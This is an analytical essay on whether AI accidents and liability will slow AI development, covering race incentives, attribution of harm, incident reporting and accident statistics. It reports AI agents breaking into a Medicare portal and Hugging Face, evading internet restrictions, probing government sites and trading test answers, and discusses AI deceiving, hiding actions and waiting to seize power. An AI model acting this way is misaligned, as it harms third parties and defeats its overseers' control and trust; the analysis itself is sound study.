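*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from use and from waiting. In the model, a firm tends to go too fast if it ignores some of the harm or stands to gain disproportionately from success. For example, suppose scaling up a technology is equally likely to bring society a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, so its expected value is zero. A firm that gains 10 from success but bears only 4 of the loss expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so it goes ahead. A firm that bears the whole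 loss but would gain 20 from success expects to gain 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it also goes ahead. If the firm's gains and losses were in the same proportion to society's, it would want the same speed as society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has only one firm, but a race in which the winner takes most of the market resembles the case with the prize of 20. Larger penalties for harm would help there, though they would have to offset the prize as well as the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a formal rule that caps how much a firm can scale up in each period, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they still thought that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had been premature, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm.

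### Shared reputation

An accident at one company can also hurt its rivals, because customers often know more about an industry's reputation than about the safety of a particular product. Trout thinks this would matter most after an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, a rare, severe and heavily publicized accident. Business customers struggle to assess the risks of a complicated AI system, so they might become wary of every developer. In the extreme case he describes, the industry collapses and people lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

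This gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but not necessarily to be careful itself. In the two-company game, suppose each company that continues causes an expected reputational loss of 3.6, which the two share equally. When deciding whether to continue, a company counts only its own half of the loss it would cause, 1.8. That is below 2, so both continue. Each then bears half of both losses and ends up with −3.6. If each had to bear the whole loss from its own decision, both would pause.

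The American nuclear industry found a partial solution. After Three Mile Island, its companies realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. It relies mostly on peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurer covers only members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout describes one case in which the institute got two senior executives at a plant owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

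The companies in that case also depended heavily on the government. The commission could take away the licence of an operator that ignored its peers, and some researchers cited by Trout think the constant threat of tougher regulation kept the arrangement working. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they had little to gain from another company's delay. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, which makes them less likely to trust each other and more likely to benefit if a rival slows down.

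A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide what went wrong. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. If AI developers helped each other keep accidents quiet, customers and competitors would learn less from those accidents and have less reason to slow down.

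Peer pressure, like the threat of lawsuits, may fail to restrain the developers who are least worried about the danger. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who doesn't mind losing money and releases a very powerful AI despite warnings.

### A race to the top?

The opposing view is that safety wins customers, so competition makes developers more careful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which customers and recruits reward a company for adopting a safer practice and its rivals copy the practice to keep up.

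Trout largely accepts this for frequent accidents that harm customers. For example, chatbots sometimes invent facts, which discourages banks from using them for their most important work. A developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage, so competition gives every developer a reason to work on it. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, because customers can't easily tell which company has made one less likely.

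Trout supports this with a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included common problems such as biased decisions, that share barely changed, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout concludes that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. The survey only modestly supports that conclusion because it measured opinions rather than spending.

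Competition can discourage safety research even when customers value the results. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would make each customer willing to pay $2 more. A company with 100 million customers would fund it because it would earn an extra $200 million. If four companies shared those customers equally, each would earn only $50 million from the project, so none would fund it alone. Rivals might also copy the results, reducing the return further. The four companies could still profit by paying for the research together.

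Weak finances can add to the pressure. Trout cites studies that found that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. For a start-up that is losing money quickly, failing to grow may be a more immediate threat than an accident that will probably never happen.

There is some evidence of a race to the top in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Altman committed OpenAI to hosting outside evaluators after Amodei had done the same for Anthropic. No law required either company to do this. But giving evaluators access burdens a company much less than a long pause would, and it doesn't oblige the company to slow down.

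Rosenbacke and colleagues think that companies should begin with easy steps of this kind. They want each laboratory to publish who has the authority to stop its work and how much time it spends building systems compared with checking them. In their review of 50 older safeguards, such as second signatures and referees, almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for others. However, the review covers safeguards that caught on, so it can't show how often somebody took the first step and nobody followed.

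Even a successful race to the top might not slow AI development. Customers who want a reliable model would usually still prefer to have it sooner, and many would see a delay as making the product worse.

### China

Even if American developers were all willing to slow down together, they might keep going because they expect Chinese developers to continue. Axios reported that American laboratories and officials feared losing their lead to China. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

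This fear can remove the middle case in the two-company game. Suppose incidents create a penalty of 2.5 for an American developer but none for its Chinese rival, because American customers and courts have little power over it. The rival continues whatever the American developer does. The American developer knows this and expects −3 if it pauses and −2.5 if it continues, so it continues too. Two American companies facing the same penalty might both have paused. If the penalty rose to 3.5, the American developer would pause, but the Chinese one would still continue.

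The example assumes that incidents don't harm Chinese developers, which is probably too pessimistic. They have their own customers, and a serious accident could also alarm the Chinese government. If Cohere is right that a Qwen model tried to upload a file without permission, Chinese systems can misbehave in similar ways. But an American company would feel less competitive pressure only if it believed its rival was slowing down, which would be hard to check from abroad.

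Governments have solved this kind of problem before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. AI would probably be harder to inspect, since a training run is easier to disguise than a missile. An accident might make rival governments more willing to try a similar agreement, but the slowdown would then come from a treaty rather than from customers and lawsuits.

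## What if the harm cannot be traced or is spread thinly?

A penalty can slow a developer only if someone knows whom to penalise and has a reason to do it. Four things can go wrong, and each reduces a term in the release condition:

- Nobody notices the harm. This reduces d, the chance of detection.
- People notice the harm but don't realise that an AI system was involved. This reduces a, the chance of attribution.
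- People know that an AI system was involved but can't tell which company's system it was. This also reduces a.
- People know whose system it was, but each of them has lost too little to sue or to switch to another product. This reduces L, the loss the developer bears.

Because the terms multiply, several modest weaknesses can remove most of the incentive to wait. Take the invented figures that introduced the release condition, but split attribution into two steps. People have a 0.6 chance of recognising AI as the cause and, if they do, a 0.5 chance of identifying the company. The delay is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $120 million. If most victims have lost too little to bother, and the developer's loss is only $1 billion, the delay is worth $12 million. Raising the chance of identifying the company to 1 would increase that to only $24 million.

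### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal AI agent to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

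Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls a day later than in American accounts:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
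| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the wait before the email as one day longer because it counts from the American date of the breach.

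The victim would probably not have noticed the breach on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI itself found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of old test and training runs.

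The Hugging Face attack began about three weeks after the Medicare breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. With the same monitoring in June, OpenAI would have had a warning well before its agents reached Hugging Face, though it might not have acted on the warning.

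When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in late August and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it had recorded the Medicare breach but had not told the Australian government, so the government could not have influenced either decision.

Australia knew exactly what had happened and who was responsible, but L was still probably close to zero for OpenAI, apart from the damage to its reputation and the new laws the case encouraged. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for a hack Albanese described as minor. OpenAI apologised, and the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

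### Agents that nobody could identify

A developer can trace harm much more easily than a victim can. OpenAI has records of what its agents did and can use them to find the websites they visited. The owner of a website has to start from unusual traffic, and if an agent sends its requests through another service, the traffic seems to come from that service.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) reports that agents had been using a web security service to get around restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March 2026. The nonprofit Transluce led the research, which was published more than six months after that date. The agents had also tried to hack three providers of public data. The researchers linked "at least some" of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

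A week later, the group published a second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It shows how much attribution can vary even among requests that passed through the same service, a Portuguese web archive. The investigation found more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, over 10,000 of which carried a tag beginning with "oai". The tag points to OpenAI, but it is weak evidence on its own because anyone could add one. The archive also recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

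In October, volunteers working with Transluce described two more cases in which they knew neither the model nor who was running it. In a third case, they could name the models, which included GLM and Grok, according to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. Knowing the model doesn't always identify who is responsible, since anyone can download a GLM model and run it. We also can't tell from these cases what share of agent activity is traceable, because the researchers could find only agents that had left evidence in public records.

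Outsiders were also the first to publicise another incident, in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an independent researcher was sharing further sites within hours of Reuters' report. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that one research group soon had credible evidence of agent activity on 23 more sites. Sydney Von Arx, a member of the group, said they had "no idea how much is out there".

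OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The total could grow, because the company was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. It said the search was costing over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips, which is less than 7% of the number it used to train Astra. The search may still slow development slightly, because those chips can't be used to train new models at the same time.

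Many of the organisations had little reason to act even after learning they had been affected. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Deleting the edits would take much less time than finding a lawyer.

### When everyone loses a little

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with transport. The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose a product raises the number of people who develop an illness from 10 in every 1,000 to 11. Among a million users, the product causes 1,000 of the 11,000 cases, but the chance that it caused any particular patient's illness is only 1 in 11.

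Civil courts usually ask whether the product more likely than not caused the harm. If every patient sued with only these statistics as evidence, all 11,000 would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 1,000 illnesses it caused. The product would have to more than double the risk before a typical patient could win. Researchers would also struggle to measure the increase from 10 to 11, because heavy users may differ from other people in ways that affect their health.

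Two American trials in March 2026 show that courts can sometimes assign blame while researchers still disagree. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health since childhood. She had suffered serious harm and could give the jury her own history, so the jury did not have to decide what the apps do to an average user. The verdict is therefore little guide to how courts would treat harms that are slight for each person. It also came long after the apps had spread around the world.

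In the other case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state brought that case, so no family had to decide whether suing was worth the trouble. But the penalty was less than Meta's revenue for a day.

Harm can also be too small for any one victim to act on, even when its cause is certain. If an AI product costs each of 50 million people $20, the total is $1 billion, but nobody will spend $500 to recover $20. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with a similar claim, can solve this problem. It works best when the losses are similar and easy to prove, as with an unlawful charge on a bill. It would be much harder to use if AI-generated falsehoods made a whole country's news slightly less reliable.

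In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the law professor Noam Kolt discusses risks of that kind, including the manipulation of public information and the weakening of political institutions. He argues that market forces are unlikely to deal with these risks, because companies that build AI don't bear the costs of diffuse harm to society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise warns that companies have weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

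As in the Tesla case, delay weakens the incentive even if the developer eventually pays in full. The managers who decided on the release may also have left by then.

Kolt's argument is consistent with the near-absence of such harms from the company filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents can show that a type of harm has occurred, how it happened and which companies journalists connected with it, but not how often it happens, because most entries come from news reports. Their counts for the most recent months will also usually be too low, because incidents can take months to become public. A database could not have included the Medicare breach, for example, until 97 days after it happened.

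The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents in March 2025 and about 1,360 by the middle of 2026, an increase of roughly 41%. AI systems may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more, and journalists paid more attention. If use had tripled over the same period and reporting had not changed, incidents per use would have fallen by about half.

The count also depends on what the editors treat as one incident. They could record OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations as a single entry about a faulty testing system, or as over 100 entries about break-ins and lesser intrusions. Most of the organisations have never appeared in the news, so an editor could not list them all separately.

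Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unrecorded by comparing two databases. Suppose one has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both. The first contains half of the incidents in the second. If the two databases are independent, the first probably contains about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 200. But the databases draw on much the same news coverage, so well-publicised incidents tend to appear in both and the estimate will be too low. It also leaves out any harm that journalists had no chance of discovering.

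### Reasons not to keep a record

A company that investigates an incident creates documents, and in an American lawsuit the other side can usually demand to see them. Suppose an engineer writes a memo in June saying that the company's AI agents are breaking into websites. If the agents do serious damage in July, the victims can use the memo to show that the company knew about the danger. Without the memo, the company could more easily claim that nobody had foreseen the damage.

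Companies already face this problem after cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach and discourage investigators from writing down their findings or recommendations, so that these can't be used in court. This protects the company in a lawsuit but makes it harder for its engineers to learn from the attack.

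OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this pattern. It had not treated the agents' use of the German wiki as a security incident. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be described in research publications. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and six reports. None of the reports seems to have covered the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons.

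But OpenAI kept records detailed enough to find the breach, and it told a victim that might never have found out. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. The email came about a week after Reuters' report on the wiki, so outside scrutiny may have hastened it, but the timing could be a coincidence.

The choice between reporting and hiding an incident can be written as a condition. Let R be the cost of reporting it, H the cost if somebody exposes it later, and q the chance of that happening. A company that cares only about profit reports if

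R < q × H

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million, being caught hiding it would cost $30 million, and the chance of being caught is 20%. Hiding the incident has an expected cost of $6 million, so the company keeps quiet. If volunteers with their own AI agents raise the chance of exposure to 40%, the expected cost of hiding rises to $12 million and the company reports. Outside researchers can therefore make companies more honest without any new law, although they need public evidence.

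### Which repairs need a formal rule?

Logs, which record what each agent did, make harm easier to detect and trace. OpenAI used them to find the Medicare breach, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of logged transcripts for similar cases in Australia and said it found none. Even without a rule, developers have a commercial reason to keep logs, because logs help engineers fix faults. But a developer worried about lawsuits may delete them early, and a victim can't read them unless the developer or a court allows it. A rule setting a minimum period for keeping logs would help prevent early deletion. It would help less with models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer never receives those logs.

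Agent identification would help people recognise that an AI system was involved and whose it was. Each agent would present a digital signature naming the company responsible when it visited a website. Even without a law, websites could encourage this by refusing unsigned agents. However, criminals would not sign, and a signature could be lost if an agent sent its request through a web archive. An agent trying to get around restrictions might also remove its own signature, so the developer would need to add it at a point the agent can't control.

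A duty to report incidents would mainly raise the chance that victims learn of the harm. This rule is formal but mild, because developers can still release systems without permission. Australia is moving towards such a duty. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) covered the government's announcement in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as recommending only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it set no rule and no start date. Albanese did say that national standards due by the end of 2026 would require companies to notify the government of incidents.

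OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included a section on detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them to outsiders. The Medicare breach may have been too minor to count as critical. A legal duty could have the same gap if it covered only severe harm.

A deadline would also have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the breach, Services Australia would have received the email by day 57 instead of day 83. But the first 54 days passed before OpenAI had recorded anything. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder, and could even discourage looking, since a company has no duty to report what it hasn't found. The rule would need to require monitoring as well. The government would also have to pass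 reports on faster, because its staff took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

Protected reporting makes honesty less risky. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation of aviation rules to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. HeadTopics reports that AI companies that notify the Australian government in time are also expected to receive some protection from penalties. This remedy also depends on formal rules, because only a government can promise not to enforce its own rules, and only legislation or a court could stop victims from using a report as evidence.

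Protection also gives a company less reason to prevent incidents. In the example above, where hiding an incident has an expected cost of $6 million, protection that cuts the cost of reporting from $10 million to $4 million makes the company report. But an incident then costs the company $4 million instead of $6 million. A government could instead double the cost of being caught hiding an incident to $60 million. Hiding would then cost $12 million on average, so the company would report at a cost of $10 million and have more reason to prevent incidents than before. However, heavier penalties for hiding incidents could make companies more reluctant to search for them.

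Better information would do little about harm that is too small for each person to act on. Someone who has lost $20 won't sue just because they can prove from a log who was responsible. Class actions can help without new rules if the losses are similar enough to combine. When the harm is to society as a whole, the state usually has to act, either by suing, as New Mexico did, or by regulating the product.

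## What if the first serious accident is a catastrophe?

Customers, courts and managers can learn only from accidents they survive. A developer that loses $10 billion over a faulty agent may take more care with the next one, but an accident that kills most people leaves nobody to change course. Even a far smaller accident would leave the developer unable to pay the damages. Incidents can therefore help prevent an AI catastrophe only if smaller accidents come first, people understand what those accidents reveal, and enough time remains to act. Critics of the self-limiting argument doubt that any of these conditions will hold.

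### How many small accidents come before a large one?

In many industries, small accidents are common and large ones are rare. One simple way to describe the pattern is a power law, in which the number of accidents that do at least x in damage is proportional to

1 ÷ x^a

The exponent a measures how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. If a large accident is r times the size of a small one, we should expect r^a accidents above the small size for each one above the large size.

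For example, compare accidents that cost at least $1 million with accidents that cost at least $1 billion, so that r is 1,000. If the size of each accident is independent of the ones before it, the formula also gives the chance that a billion-dollar accident comes early:

| Exponent a | Accidents above $1 million for each one above $1 billion | Chance that the first accident is above $1 billion | Chance that at least one of the first ten is |
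|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 126 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 6% | 48% |

If a is 1, people will probably see hundreds of smaller accidents before the first billion-dollar one. If a is 0.4, they have about an even chance of seeing fewer than ten.

Nuclear accidents suggest some realistic values for the exponent a. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts it at about 0.7 for nuclear losses. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gets 0.4 from the largest accident's share of the damage. When a is below 1, the largest accident in a long record should account for about 1 − a of the total damage on average. In the database behind *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which covers 174 accidents since 1946, Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the damage, as expected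 if a is 0.4. But an estimate based on one accident's share is fragile, since the same calculation before March 2011 would have had to use a different accident.

A power law may understate the size of the largest accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", meaning that they are even larger than the pattern of smaller accidents would predict. If the same is true of AI, the table overstates the number of warnings. The nuclear industry's own safety analyses also underestimated the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion, by a factor of about 100 according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*.

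Even so, the nuclear industry gets plenty of warnings. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* forecasts roughly one accident a year costing at least $20 million, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. At a constant rate, an accident at least that costly would happen about once every 72 years on average, or once for about every 72 accidents above the $20 million threshold.

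A similar estimate for AI would be hard to make, because many incidents go unrecorded and few have a dollar figure. Suppose the Hugging Face attack cost $400,000, the rough figure used earlier, and the kind of attack Amodei fears would cost $400 billion. The second figure is a million times the first, so with an exponent of 0.5 there would be 1,000 incidents at least as costly as the Hugging Face attack for each catastrophe.

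That would be reassuring if future AI systems resembled the ones having accidents now. But the calculation is valid only if any accident could have been the large one. An agent that can't take over computers across the internet won't do so however many accidents it has, while a more capable successor might do so in its first.

### What a clean record proves

A developer might argue that its systems are safe because they have never had a serious accident. Suppose a system has completed n tasks without one, and each task carries the same independent chance of an accident, p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5%:

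(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system completes n tasks without a serious accident, the 95% upper limit on its accident rate is approximately 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tasks without a serious accident, the limit is 0.03%. If customers then give the system a million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would mean 300 serious accidents a day.

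It takes a very long record to rule out rare accidents. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, the world's nuclear reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years by 2012, with three to five accidents that damaged the core, depending on how one counts Fukushima. Even if there had been none, that record would have shown only, by the rule of three, that the rate was below about one in 3,300 to 5,000 reactor-years.

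The rule fails if the system changes between trials, because p changes too. Suppose the developer replaces the system that completed 10,000 tasks with a more capable model. After the new model completes its first 100 tasks without an accident, its own record only shows that the accident rate is below 3%, a limit 100 times higher than the old model's. The old record is still some evidence if the two models are similar, but a developer releases a new model because it can do things that the old one could not. The chance of an accident can also change without a new model, for example when a customer gives an agent access to a bank account.

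The trials may not be independent either. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent on nearly identical tasks, a flaw that affects one copy will probably affect many others, so 1,000 clean runs provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and counting them as 700 separate failures would be misleading.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which people gradually become less worried after years without a disaster, also depends on the technology staying the same. A developer that releases a new AI system every few months may never collect enough evidence about one before replacing it.

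### Do small accidents have the same causes as large ones?

Even if small accidents come first, they may have little to do with the catastrophe that follows. Safety engineers have argued about this for decades. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied industrial accident records and reported in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that minor accidents and deaths have the same causes, so a company could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

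Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. A more basic problem is that some hazards rarely kill and others often do. Suppose a factory has 100 minor injuries a year. Of these, 95 are small cuts and sprains, and the other five come from machinery that could easily have killed someone. If the factory prevents half the cuts and sprains, its injury rate falls by almost half, but the risk of a death hardly changes.

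The triangle has some value. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a fatal accident. Careless management can cause both. Minor injuries are therefore a rough indicator of danger, but a company can improve that indicator without reducing the danger.

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the best-known example. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's personal-injury figures had been improving, but such figures count injuries like slips and cuts, which are a very poor guide to whether a tower's level gauge works. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found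 that BP had mistaken better injury figures at its American refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

There had been more relevant warnings. The US Chemical Safety Board found that most startups of the same tower in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and that BP had not investigated them as near misses. These startups did not affect the injury figures because nobody was hurt, but they had much more to do with the cause of the explosion than minor injuries did.

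AI developers could make the same mistake. A developer could cut customer complaints by 90% while its agents became more likely to exceed their authority when unmonitored. The same difficulty applies to Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

### Can developers work out what went wrong?

People also have to find the cause of an accident before they can learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this point in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In January 1967, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable fault in a wire near a leaky cooling line. The pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions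 that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers cannot do this, because training produces a model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. They write that when a model misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. In August 2025 they cited the example of excessive flattery, which persisted months after it had attracted widespread attention.

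The 2026 incidents partly support them. OpenAI found and fixed specific, ordinary software faults in the systems meant to contain its agents. The company had more trouble with the models themselves, and had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra soon after its predecessor had passed a test based on the attack. Developers seem to understand their containment systems better than their models. If so, they can learn a lot about containment from an accident, but much less about whether the next model will try to escape.

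### Would there be time to act?

Even many warnings can leave little time to respond. Suppose there is one incident a month and one catastrophe for every 32 incidents, so the average wait for a catastrophe is 32 months. If companies run ten times as many agents and the risk per agent stays the same, the average wait falls to about three months. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 began quickly enough to matter on that timescale, but a jury verdict that took as long as the one against Tesla would come far too late.

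Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most dangerous systems will not give any warning. They think a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop at the last moment. They also argue that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI "a tenth of the way to superintelligence" would not destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, a power law fitted to today's accidents can't predict how many warnings to expect.

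Any warning would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and they expect people to misread it. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might use the disaster to argue for developing AI faster. They might say that the danger lay in the wrong people having the technology, and that the public should let the companies hurry to build better AI for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into ignoring its safeguards, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

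Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he says that if AI improves gradually, developers can correct systems as they go. He also expects AI systems to fail in ways that don't cause extinction before any fail in ways that do. On this view, a warning could come before any attempt to take over the world, just as dishonest employees rarely wait to steal until they can seize the whole company. An AI system that tricks a company into transferring money, for instance, would show that systems can deceive people for their own ends.

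But gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee a warning. Sailors planning a mutiny usually keep quiet until they think they can win, even if their numbers grow slowly. An AI system's abilities to seize power, deceive and judge its own chances might all improve gradually. If it gets good at deceiving and at judging its chances before it can seize power, it has no reason to make an attempt that would fail.

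The chance of an early warning then depends largely on how varied AI systems are and how often they overestimate their strength. Suppose ten independently built systems would each turn on their developers if they thought they could succeed, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking so while it is still weak. The chance that at least one acts too early and is exposed is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If all ten are copies of one model and judge the situation in the same way, the chance is only 20%. The leading developers train their own models, which adds some variety, but they use similar methods, and each runs a huge number of copies.

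### Who would recognise a warning?

After an accident, people have to work out what caused it. Suppose an AI system that manages an electricity grid causes a blackout that kills several hundred people. The operator might first blame a software update, the software supplier might blame the operator, and politicians might blame years of underinvestment. By the time investigators established that the system had ignored its instructions, most people would have stopped following the story. Those who already worried about AI disobeying instructions would see the blackout as a warning, while others might see it as a reason to spend more on the grid.

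Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people need to prepare before the accident happens. They give the response to the COVID pandemic as an example of what happens without preparation. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Instead, such research largely continued, and the subject became more political. Their example of a prepared response is the American invasion of Iraq after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the opportunity. Preparation evidently makes a strong response more likely, but not necessarily an appropriate one.

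### What the 2026 incidents show

The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence about superintelligence than they might seem. Shah's view implies that weaker systems will fail visibly before stronger ones become dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weaker systems to fail visibly. They disagree with Shah about what happens later, and no incident has involved a system able to defeat humanity.

The incidents are better evidence of how people react. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs, such as models that tried to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug". They predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, it wouldn't be news. In 2026 it was major news, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, and governments began investigations. This counts against their prediction, though the pauses were short and both companies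 went on to release more capable models.

OpenAI also responded much as they had warned, by using the attack to help train a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber. That may have been sensible, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. But a company would have good commercial reasons to do this even if it were unwise.

The evidence also poses a problem for Shah's view. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach until a more conspicuous attack prompted it to search its records, and a system that deliberately hid its actions would presumably be much harder to catch.

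The reactions fit the idea that a warning mainly influences people who are prepared for it. Amodei had worried for years about losing control of AI, and he treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot. Trump, who had no comparable concern, rejected a slowdown. OpenAI had already written a definition of dangerous capabilities, so it could judge its next model against that.

### Can preventing accidents backfire?

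If small accidents provide useful warnings, preventing them might make a catastrophe more likely. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne make this argument in *AI Survival Stories*. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development. By 2040, developers have built a system that can get around the safety technology, and it destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned further development in time.

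Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety* for a different reason. They argue that safety measures may let AI systems become more powerful before they fail, which would make the eventual failure more harmful.

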